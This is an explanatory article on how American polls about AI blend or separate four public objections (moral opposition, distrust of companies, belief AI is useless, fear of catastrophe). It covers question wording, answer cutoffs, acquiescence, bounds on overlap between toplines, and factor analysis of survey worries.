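# What the public objects to in AI: how surveys separate or blend moral opposition, distrust of companies, belief that AI is useless, and fear of catastrophe

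## Four objections to AI and the polls that measure them

Most Americans worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and most want it regulated. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. The center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% felt more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% felt more excited than concerned. Three months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

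Neither number shows why people are concerned. Someone might answer "more concerned than excited" because they think AI is immoral, that the companies selling it are dishonest, that it is useless, or that it will kill everyone. These could be four separate groups that would disagree as soon as anyone proposed a law, or one group that holds all four views, in which case the distinctions matter much less. The overall percentages, which pollsters call the topline, are consistent with either possibility.

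### The four objections

Moral opposition is the view that making or using AI is wrong in itself, whatever its benefits. Ruth, a hypothetical church organist, considers music that nobody meant a kind of forgery, and she thinks a machine that wrote better hymns would make the forgery worse. She wants AI kept out of whole areas of life, by law if necessary. Certifying AI as safe would not change her mind, because she was never worried about accidents.

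Company distrust is the view that the firms and executives building AI will not act in the public's interest. Walt, an electrician, has nothing against the technology and would welcome it in a public hospital, but he objects to the people who own it. He wants outsiders to inspect the companies, the companies to pay for the damage they do, and their executives to be held accountable.

Denise does the billing at a law office that bought a chatbot, and she spends her mornings correcting it. She believes AI is useless, meaning that it does not work well, is overrated, or meets no real need. Talk of human extinction seems to her like advertising. She wants software firms to stop pushing AI into every product and governments to stop giving it land and electricity.

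Owen uses AI every day and finds it astonishing, which is why it frightens him. His objection is fear of catastrophe, the worry that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. He wants independent tests before release, limits on the pace of development, and a deal with China.

The four are easier to tell apart by how they would react to good news about AI than by their complaints. Suppose a panel of scientists announced that AI was safe and would make everyone richer. Owen would be relieved, Denise would ask to see it do her invoices, and Walt would ask who paid the scientists. Ruth would still object. Saying that one would oppose AI even if it proved safe and beneficial is called consequence insensitivity, and it is the clearest sign that an objection is moral.

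One person can hold several of these objections. Someone can think today's chatbots work poorly and still expect future systems to be deadly, or can distrust a company at first and later come to see its product as morally wrong.

### Worries that belong to no single objection

Many of the most common complaints about AI do not show which of these four groups a person belongs to. Job loss is the clearest example. Walt sees owners pocketing other people's wages, Ruth sees work losing its dignity, Denise expects to deal with a worse clerk, and Owen sees an early sign of machines taking over decisions that humans used to make. All four would choose job loss in a survey. The same is largely true of complaints about privacy, misinformation, dependence on AI and environmental damage. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes the backlash as such a mixture, with people fearing for their jobs,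 their electricity bills and the environment and resenting the wealthy getting even richer.

Job loss is usually the most common of these worries. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to mean fewer American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 37-country survey. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws heavily on American and British surveys, also ranks unemployment among the most prominent risks people see, but it found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect to lose their own job to AI in the next few years.

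Job loss is not always the top concern, however. In November 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to give their reasons in their own words, and "loss of human jobs" was the top reason, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). In June 2025 Pew put a similar open question to the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of this group named the erosion of human skills and connections, 18% named damage to accurate information and 17% named the difficulty of controlling AI. Job loss was not among the leading reasons it discussed. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), more people rated hacking a "high risk" (73%) than job loss (65%) or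 people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%). Also, people who predict that AI will reduce the number of jobs may or may not hold that against it.

### American opinion in late 2026

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, and most of the change came in 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals reached a mass audience. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Excitement fell from 18% to 9% over the same period.

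Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has changed within age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. The two shifts roughly cancel out. Other surveys also show a different trend. Gallup (2026), which polls with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026.

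The pace of development worries more people than AI in general does. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right speed (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Here too, Ruth, Walt, Denise and Owen could all say "too quickly" and mean four different things.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data in November 2026, compares five surveys. The table shows how much the size of the negative majority depends on the answer choices a pollster offers. The Gallup share of people who see more harm than good comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, and the Annenberg row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

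| Poll (2026) | What people chose between | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | More harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg | Negative or positive impact on the country over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

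Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all of these surveys, but the ratio runs from nearly six to one in Pew's to about four to three in the Ipsos one. Much of that difference comes from how the surveys handle people in the middle. Pew lets them say "equally", and 37% do. The Ipsos question left almost nobody undecided, and many of those people evidently chose "good".

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, and the gap is wider on more pointed questions. On Pew's question it is 7 points (56% of Democrats, 49% of Republicans). On whether AI is moving too fast, it is 22 points (76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans). In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Opinion is more positive elsewhere. Axios cites Stanford figures in which 59% of respondents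 worldwide in 2025 expected more good than harm from AI.

### How to read a poll

All five surveys in the table start from a random sample, but not everyone sampled responds. Pew, for example, draws home addresses at random from the Postal Service's files and mails invitations to join a panel that takes surveys regularly. Of the panelists Pew approached in June 2025, 88% responded, but Kennedy and colleagues put the cumulative response rate at 3%, counting people who ignored the first invitation or later dropped out.

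Pollsters recruit opt-in samples from volunteers, through advertisements, reward sites and the like, instead of drawing people at random. Such samples are common in polling about AI, and Roser left out all polls that used them. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three random-sample panels and three opt-in samples, nearly 30,000 people in total, and compared their answers with 28 facts from government surveys and records. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* gives an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, the group whose views on AI are changing fastest, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

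Pew traced much of the opt-in error to people who say yes to almost anything. Among opt-in respondents, 8% answered "yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. The problem may have grown since. Langer (2026) cited tests for AI bots in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to the American pollsters' professional association. The tests found signs of bots in 6% to 20% of cases on most of the online panels examined, and in 41% on one.

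Pollsters of both kinds then weight their results. If young men make up 10% of the country and 5% of the sample, each young man's answers count twice. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, such as age, race, education and party loyalty. Undark, a science magazine, points out that a weighted sample still includes only people who are willing to answer polls.

The margin of error covers only sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population. For a random sample of $n$ people it is at most $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, and 95 samples in 100 should fall within that distance of the true figure. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, for which the formula gives 2.1 points. The center reports 2.9, mainly because weighting adds noise by counting some answers more than others. The margin is larger for small groups, at nearly 5 points for 400 people before any weighting.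 The rise in Pew's "more concerned" figure from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. Opt-in polls often report a margin of error too. Langer quotes the association's view that this is "misleading", since the formula assumes a random sample and these polls don't use one.

Correlation measures whether two answers tend to come from the same people. It runs from −1 (everyone who holds one view rejects the other, and the reverse) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (exactly the same people hold both). For two yes-or-no questions A and B,

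$$r = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares saying yes to each and $p_{AB}$ is the share saying yes to both. Suppose half the public distrusts AI companies and half thinks AI immoral. If the two views have nothing to do with each other, a quarter of people will hold both, and $r$ is 0. If 35% hold both, $r$ is 0.4.

Topline results don't show $p_{AB}$, the share of people who hold both of two views. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk of job loss and 62% saw a high risk of people becoming unable to decide things without AI, so the share who saw both could be anything from 27% to 62%. Finding the actual share requires a cross-tabulation, which breaks down the answers to one question by the answers to another, and pollsters publish these mostly for age, sex and party.

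Respondents who agree with everything can make unrelated beliefs look correlated. Suppose two unrelated beliefs are each held by 20% of honest respondents, and 8% of the sample says yes to both without reading the questions. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.24. If half of honest respondents held each belief, the same 8% would raise it only to 0.07. Indiscriminate agreement therefore exaggerates the links between rare objections more than those between common ones.

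### Who pays for AI polls

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation, is the Pew Research Center's main funder. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, run AP-NORC together. Quinnipiac University runs its own poll, and the Annenberg center is part of the University of Pennsylvania. ABC News and The Washington Post hire Ipsos to run their polls, and The Economist hires YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel. The Harris Poll and HarrisX, both owned by the marketing group Stagwell, poll for a center at Harvard. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that they found 74% of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

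AI companies and advocacy groups also commission surveys, and Dreksler and colleagues had to draw on reports from companies and think tanks alongside academic work. A sponsor with a stake in the answer can slant a survey without faking anything, by choosing which objections to ask about, how to phrase them and which results to put in the press release. A group that wants safety rules will choose differently from a company that wants fewer of them. Roser used only surveys that publish their full questions and results, which is a fair minimum standard for sponsored polls too.

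## How a survey question can blend different objections

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Ruth, Walt, Denise and Owen could all be in that 52% for different reasons, which are lost in stages. The pollster lets each respondent decide what "AI" means, then asks for one overall feeling. Pollsters who ask for reasons usually supply the list. Finally, the pollster decides how strong an answer must be to count as worry. A different choice at any stage can produce a very different number from the same public.

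### What people take "AI" to mean

Dreksler and colleagues note in their review that "AI is not just one thing." Researchers have asked about driverless cars, chatbots, facial recognition, AI in medicine, and algorithms and robots in general. The public may not separate these sharply. In a 2018 survey cited in the review, replacing the word "AI" with "robots" made little difference to which applications people thought used the technology.

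Some pollsters define AI for respondents. In its June 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) told respondents that AI learns tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". That definition covers the chatbot that spoils Denise's mornings, phone dictation, and the systems that frighten Owen.

People's answers depend on which use of AI comes to mind. In the same survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 12% wanted AI to play no role in forecasting the weather, while 66% wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. The same half of the sample answered both questions, so at least 54% rejected AI matchmakers without rejecting AI weather forecasts. When a pollster asks those people about "AI" in general, they have to pick one use or somehow average the two.

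Answers about one use of AI can reverse when the question becomes more specific. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), which collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults, respondents leaned against AI in warfare when the question was general. When the pollster described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported it than opposed it.

### One feeling in place of several

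Respondents to Pew's question about excitement and concern weigh the two feelings themselves, and Pew sees only the result. Owen, who is both amazed and frightened, might say "more concerned" or "equally". The question's reference to "daily life" may also steer him away from his real worry, about systems that don't exist yet. Many people share his mixed view. Kennedy and colleagues found that 15% of adults rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high.

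Answers can differ depending on whether a question asks about AI's impact on society or on the respondent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 40% of respondents expected AI's impact on society over the next twenty years to be negative, but only 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. The share expecting a positive impact was 16% for society and 23% for themselves.

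The answer choices seem to affect enthusiasm much more than concern. *California AI Compass*, a study that Diffusion ran with TechEquity Collaborative and two other partners, surveyed 1,400 Californians about a month before Pew's June 2025 poll. It found 55% more concerned than excited and 33% more excited, with 12% in neither group. Pew found 50% more concerned and 10% more excited, with 38% choosing "equally". Two spring 2026 polls of voters show a similar pattern. Fox News found 54% unfavorable to AI and 43% favorable, while an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found 46% negative and 26% favorable, with more than a quarter in between. In both comparisons, the poll with the larger middle group had a slightly smaller negative share and a far smaller positive one. The samples differ, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that many people who pick "excited"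 when pressed are only mildly excited.

A "don't know" option can absorb a large share of respondents. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, and offered "don't you know enough about it to say" as an answer. 47% said AI's leaders did not represent them, 5% said they did, and 46% said they didn't know enough. Counting only people with an opinion would raise the share who felt unrepresented from 47% to 90%.

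Pollsters can avoid the adding-up problem by letting people report several feelings. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Those shares total 139%, so at least about a fifth of respondents picked two or more of the three. Denise would probably choose "skeptical", which Pew's question doesn't offer.

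### Supplied lists and people's own words

A pollster who wants reasons can offer a list or leave a blank box. The two methods give startlingly different results for job loss.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). From a list of 20 possible harms, respondents flagged every one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, at 64%.

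In a June 2025 Pew survey, everyone rated both AI's risks and its benefits to society, but each person could be asked to explain only one of the two ratings. In one half of the sample, Pew asked people who rated the risks "high" or "very high" to type their main reason in their own words. In the other half, it asked people who rated the benefits "low" or "very low" to do the same. Researchers sorted the replies into categories, sometimes putting one reply in several. About 9% of the first group and 7% of the second mentioned job loss (Pew Research Center, 2025).

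| Reason in people's own words | Rated risks high (1,515 people) | Rated benefits low (421 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 32% |
| Damages accurate information | 18% | 8% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | 7% |
| Bad uses, such as scams and hacking | 11% | 7% |
| Job loss | 9% | 7% |
| AI is unproven, don't trust it | 6% | 8% |
| Don't trust tech companies | 2% | 1% |
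| Dislike AI generally, or AI is unnecessary | 1% | 9% |
| No answer | 16% | 22% |

The gap between 64% and 9% is wider than it looks, because Pew's 9% is a share of only the people who rated the risks high. As a share of all adults, it is about 5%. Both figures are correct, but Anthropic measured how many people are worried about job loss once somebody mentions it, while Pew measured how many bring it up themselves as their main reason for thinking AI risky.

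Distrust of companies shows the same effect. Only 2% of the people who rated the risks high mentioned distrust of tech companies when they answered in their own words. Yet when Anthropic's survey asked Americans directly, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Many people evidently distrust the companies but don't think of that as a risk of AI.

Only 1% of people who rated AI's risks high said they disliked AI or found it unnecessary, compared with 9% of those who rated its benefits low. That difference is too large to be chance, even with only 421 people in the smaller group. A questionnaire that asks only about risks will mostly miss people who think AI is useless, since uselessness isn't much of a risk.

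Typed answers have their own weaknesses. Some people leave the box empty, and those who fill it in tend to give one reason when they may have several. Researchers can also blend objections when they sort the replies. Pew's category for general dislike or needlessness would include both Ruth and Denise. Its "control" category included fears of AI taking over, but also a reply from a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". His complaint was about legislators as much as machines. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the replies mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a detail that is lost when replies are only counted by category.

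Lists of supplied answers also lose detail, because a respondent can tick a word without meaning what the pollster meant. Many lists include "privacy", for example. In the focus groups for *California AI Compass*, people who said they worried about privacy were mostly describing ways that companies could use their information against them, by turning them down for jobs, raising their prices or denying them services. A pollster would record this as a concern about data collection, when most of these people were objecting to what companies could do with the data.

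Lists also leave out some objections. People who wrote to the pollster for Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* objected to having no choice, and one man complained that Google ran an AI query whenever he searched for something. His complaint could come from resentment of the company, like Walt's, or impatience with the product, like Denise's. A list made up entirely of harms also has no natural place for Ruth's objection, because she would object to AI even if it were harmless.

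Some questions combine several objections in one answer option. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports a question that had people choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve their lives and one about its risks to their quality of life, "through potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". Research!America can track the share choosing the second statement from 2020 to 2026, but it cannot tell from the trend whether concerns about jobs, privacy or data drove the change.

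### How worried a person must be to count

Most pollsters ask people how worried they are on a scale, then choose a cut-off and report one number. In June 2025 Pew asked how concerned people were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Some 24% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned. A headline could therefore accurately put the worried share at 24%, 51% or 82%, and Kennedy and colleagues chose 51%.

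Anthropic set a low cut-off, counting everyone who chose the second point ("somewhat worried") or higher on a five-point scale. Its figure for a similar fear, that AI will leave people unable to think for themselves, was 56%. Pew used about the same cut-off for its 82%. The remaining gap probably arose because Anthropic let respondents skip any harm that didn't concern them personally, while Pew asked everyone to rate the problem for society.

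Question formats can also differ within one survey. Anthropic's respondents could select any number of 20 fears but only three of 17 hopes. Anthropic warns against comparing the 48% who chose the top hope, curing diseases, with the 64% who selected job loss as a fear. Doing so could wrongly suggest that Americans fear AI more than they hope for anything from it. The sample of 52,000 doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample only makes the results for each question more precise.

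Different objections are harder to tell apart when a survey sets a low cut-off for counting someone as concerned. A person with one strong objection will often say they are "somewhat" concerned about several other things, and so will a person with no strong objection.

### Saying yes, and what came before

In survey research, acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with, or expressing concern about, almost anything. Pollsters handle it in different ways. Kennedy and colleagues looked for people who skipped most questions or always chose the first or last answer, and removed three out of more than 5,000. AIPI, an advocacy group that polls on AI policy, adjusted respondents' weights in *AI Crosstabs* (2026) according to whether they had passed attention checks.

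One test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is to give the same people opposite statements and count how many accept both. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes close to this. It found that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% agreed with both. That doesn't prove acquiescence, because a technology can have both kinds of outcome. Two other statements in the survey do conflict, that AI will make life better for the average person (45.4%) and that it will make life worse (34.9%). Those shares add up to only 80%, so it is possible that nobody agreed with both.

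The effect of acquiescence depends on the direction of the questions. When every question begins "How concerned are you", acquiescence strengthens the apparent links between worries, as in the earlier example of two unrelated beliefs. But if a survey also asks whether people trust AI companies, an agreeable person would say they were concerned about AI *and* that they trusted the companies, which would make fear and distrust look less connected than they are.

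Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In *California AI Compass*, people tended to start out positive about innovation, but became less optimistic once the researchers asked who would benefit. Two focus groups of ten people can't show how large this effect is, but a poll that asked that question first would probably get less optimistic answers than one that asked it last.

To guard against order effects, Pew reverses the order of "excited" and "concerned" for some respondents, asks some about risks first and others about benefits first, and records the order in the data file so that researchers can check whether it affected the answers. It also asks the summary question early, right after one about how much people have heard about AI.

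The rest of the questionnaire, however, came in the same order for everyone. Before typing their reasons, all respondents had answered questions about telling AI-made pictures from real ones, about how much control they had over AI in their lives, and about AI making people worse at doing things on their own. The three most common reasons for rating the risks high were the erosion of human abilities, damage to accurate information and loss of control. The earlier questions may well have made people more likely to think of those reasons, though the results don't show by how much. None of the earlier AI questions mentioned jobs. In Slingshot Strategies' spoken answers, the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation.

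### What two toplines reveal about overlap

Even when a pollster asks about two objections separately and clearly, the overall percentages don't show whether the same people hold both. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

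Imagine 100 people who match those figures. Seventy-three are worried about survival and 27 are not. To make the overlap as small as possible, let all 27 of the unworried be distrustful. That accounts for 27 of the 74 distrustful people, and the other 47 have to come from the worried group. To make the overlap as large as possible, let all 73 worried people be distrustful, plus one more. The share holding both views therefore lies between 47% and 73%. In general,

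$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; p_{AB} \;\le\; \min(p_A, p_B)$$

If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.73 × 0.74, or 54%. The formula for correlation from the previous section turns each overlap into a value of $r$. Its denominator is $\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27 \times 0.74 \times 0.26} = 0.195$, so

$$r_{\min} = \frac{0.47 - 0.54}{0.195} \approx -0.36 \qquad r_{\max} = \frac{0.73 - 0.54}{0.195} \approx +0.97$$

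| Share of the public | Smallest overlap | Unrelated views | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried and distrustful | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Worried only | 26% | 19% | 0% |
| Distrustful only | 27% | 20% | 1% |
| Neither | 0% | 7% | 26% |
| Correlation | −0.36 | 0 | +0.97 |

Quinnipiac's toplines are equally consistent with both columns. With the smallest overlap, everyone who is calm about human survival distrusts the executives, so a politician who talked about both subjects would address at least one concern of every voter. With the largest overlap, almost exactly the same people hold both objections, so adding the second to a speech would reach one more voter in a hundred.

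At least 47% of Americans both fear AI and distrust its makers, but this is not evidence that the two views are connected, because any two views each held by nearly three-quarters of people must overlap by at least that much. Counting only strong answers increases the uncertainty. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned about survival and 45% had no trust at all in AI company leaders. Anywhere from 0% to 38% of respondents could hold both views, and the correlation could be anything from −0.71 to +0.87.

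Breaking each answer down by party may not help either. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of supporters. In the first, 90% are worried and 90% are distrustful. In the second, 56% are worried and 58% are distrustful. The national averages would still be 73% and 74%. The share of people who are both worried and distrustful would be between 80% and 90% in the first party and between 14% and 56% in the second, so the national range would still be 47% to 73%. Finding the actual share requires a table that cross-tabulates the two attitudes, or the raw answers from which to make one.

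### Who publishes the tables

AIPI released cross-tabulations by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote for a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) breaks down its results by how much people use AI, as do Kennedy and colleagues. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac's September release reports its survival and trust results separately.

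Tables showing how one attitude relates to another are rarer. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a result from one, based on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Those two figures are consistent with any correlation from −0.15 to +0.42. But Jain also reported that 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue, which means that about 2% did both. The correlation is therefore about 0.04, or at most 0.15 after allowing for rounding. People who expected extinction were hardly more likely than anyone else to call AI a top issue. The full tables are available only to paying subscribers.

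Anthropic published a similar comparison, in which about a fifth of people who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Neither question's overall result could have shown that the people who feared dependence were the less dependent group.

Researchers could answer more questions with raw data than with any published table, and Pew releases datasets from its panel surveys. Dreksler and colleagues advise readers to check disaggregated results instead of relying on a pollster's summary. Their review also describes a database of 1,872 survey questions about AI from 218 studies, and the database's creators hope to add the raw answers.

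Splitting a sample makes estimates less certain because each group is smaller than the whole. AIPI's poll included 55 Hispanic voters, and the margin of error for a random sample of that size is 13 points. Cross-tabulating two attitudes can also produce small groups. If fear and distrust were unrelated in a poll of 1,000 people, only about 70 would hold neither view, and any claim about what else those 70 believed would be very uncertain.

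## Do the objections rise and fall together?

Quinnipiac University's overall percentages are consistent with any correlation from −0.36 to +0.97 between fear for human survival and distrust of AI executives. Researchers who have each person's answers can calculate the actual correlation for every pair of questions in a survey. Several teams have done this with lists of worries about AI and found that people who worry about one harm tend to worry about the others. How the four objections relate to one another is much less clear, because the lists consist almost entirely of harms and rarely include distrust of executives or the belief that AI is useless.

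### How factor analysis works

A survey with 16 questions has 120 pairs of questions, and so 120 correlations. Factor analysis is a way of summarizing them. The researcher supposes that each person has an underlying level of worry that no question measures directly, and that every answer partly reflects it:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$, measured as its difference from the average answer. The factor, $f_i$, is the person's underlying level of worry. The loading, $\lambda_j$, is how strongly question $j$ reflects the factor, and the remainder, $e_{ij}$, is everything else that affected the answer. For example, two equally worried people may answer a question about job loss differently because one of them works in a call center. The remainder includes that difference, as well as the effect of accidental clicks.

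If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If one factor reproduces them badly, the researcher can add a second, which gives each person two underlying levels instead of one.

Researchers choose the name for a factor themselves, because factor analysis only calculates the loadings. A factor behind answers about AI harms might be general concern about AI, but the loadings would be the same if it were dislike of new technology, a gloomy temperament, or a habit of ticking the rightmost box.

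Researchers usually decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. A table for 16 questions has 16 eigenvalues, which add up to 16. The largest is the amount of variation that the best single score can capture, measured in questions. An eigenvalue of 8 means that one weighted sum of the answers captures as much variation as eight questions, or half the total. One common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since anything smaller captures less than a single question. Researchers also plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest in a scree plot and keep the factors whose eigenvalues come before the line levels off.

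### Sixteen worries and one factor

In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes studies and a podcast, surveyed 403 Americans through its own recruitment site. The team had compiled a list of 16 complaints about AI from the internet, including misinformation, scams, job loss, superintelligence and the possible suffering of AI systems. Participants saw the complaints one at a time, in random order, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4.

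All 120 correlations were positive and averaged 0.48. Travis M., in *Study Report*, adds that a single factor accounted for about 50% of the variation in answers and infers that it makes sense to speak of a person's overall level of concern about AI.

Suppose half the public worries about job loss and half worries about misinformation. A correlation of 0.48 would mean that 74% of the people who worry about job loss also worry about misinformation, compared with 50% if the two worries were unrelated. The connection is strong, but about a quarter of the people with one worry wouldn't have the other.

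Travis M. presents the correlations and the factor as two separate pieces of evidence, but they are really one. If all 16 questions correlated equally at 0.48, the largest eigenvalue would be

$$1 + 15 \times 0.48 = 8.2$$

which is 51% of 16. Any set of 16 questions whose correlations average 0.48 must have a first eigenvalue at least that large, so the dominant factor follows from the average correlation.

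A dominant first factor doesn't rule out a second one. If the 16 worries fell into two sets of eight, such as everyday harms and catastrophes, and correlated at 0.60 within a set and 0.375 across sets, the average correlation would still be 0.48 and the first eigenvalue would still be 8.2. But the second eigenvalue would be 2.2, compared with 0.52 if every pair correlated equally. The first bar on a scree plot would be much taller than the rest in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at that bar would miss the split.

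The study gives some evidence about catastrophe fear, because three of its 16 items come close to it: superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and handing more and more control to AI. Concern about each of these rose with concern about every other item, including low-quality AI content and plagiarism. So people who share Owen's worries don't seem to be a separate group that dismisses everyday harms.

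Some of the variation that general concern doesn't explain in each answer is meaningful too. More conservative participants were somewhat less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but political outlook had no noticeable connection with any of the other 14 worries. Ordinary political views about inequality can explain that pattern, but general concern can't. Demographic traits, including politics, together explained only 8% of the variation in people's average concern.

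The team also randomly assigned about half the participants to read one sentence about each worry, while the rest read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent. The longer version raised average concern by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that people answered from an attitude they already had, but it could also be because many participants skimmed the descriptions.

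A larger survey gives a very similar figure for the correlation. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. They report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks people, of 0.87. For $k$ questions with an average correlation of $r$,

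$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

so an alpha of 0.87 with eight questions implies an average correlation of about 0.46. Both samples came from opt-in panels, which attract more people who say yes to everything, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared flaw.

### What the list of harms leaves out

Travis M. names four topics that became prominent too late for the study: a financial bubble around AI companies, data centers' effects on nearby residents, AI's energy and water use, and children's access to inappropriate content. For comparing the four objections, though, the study's larger gaps are distrust of companies and the belief that AI is useless.

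The closest item to company distrust is concentration of power, which the study defined as a few "individuals, corporations, or governments" gaining control over society. Someone could fear that while trusting today's firms, or distrust those firms without expecting them to take over anything. The closest item to uselessness is low-quality AI content, but that question was about bad articles and pictures crowding out good ones, not about whether AI does its job.

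Denise thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch and that a chatbot that can't process an invoice won't replace many people. She might score near the bottom across the whole list, alongside people who love AI, although she would happily vote to keep it out of her office.

People who think AI is useless may also be alarmed about it, in the way that some people dislike everything about a politician, or they may find the alarm silly. A high average correlation among harms is therefore compatible with either possibility, and the 16 questions can't distinguish between them.

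### How answering habits change the correlations

Participants in the Clearer Thinking study used the same five answer options 16 times in a row. In a survey like this, acquiescence and other habits, such as avoiding or favoring the ends of the scale, raise every correlation, producing a pattern that looks just like a general factor.

A Pew survey from August 2024 gives some idea of how much the answer scale matters. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analyzed nine of its questions, answered by 5,255 adults in a random sample. Six asked about specific concerns, such as privacy, job loss and impersonation, and used the same five-point scale. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned, whether they trusted AI to make important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. Each of these had its own three answer options.

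Rafe and colleagues measured the links with Cramér's V, a statistic for answers that fall into categories, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. V ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 among the six concerns, but only from 0.13 to 0.18 between the concerns and the trust question, and from 0.09 to 0.17 between the concerns and the regulation question. For five-point questions, V is usually lower than an ordinary correlation, so the concerns were probably at least as closely connected in this random sample as in the Clearer Thinking study.

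Rafe and colleagues attribute the drop to the different answer formats. Trust and regulation may instead be separate subjects from worry. The study's data can't show which explanation is right, because the format and the subject changed together. A pollster could test this by asking about trust on the concern scale, or about a few concerns on the trust scale.

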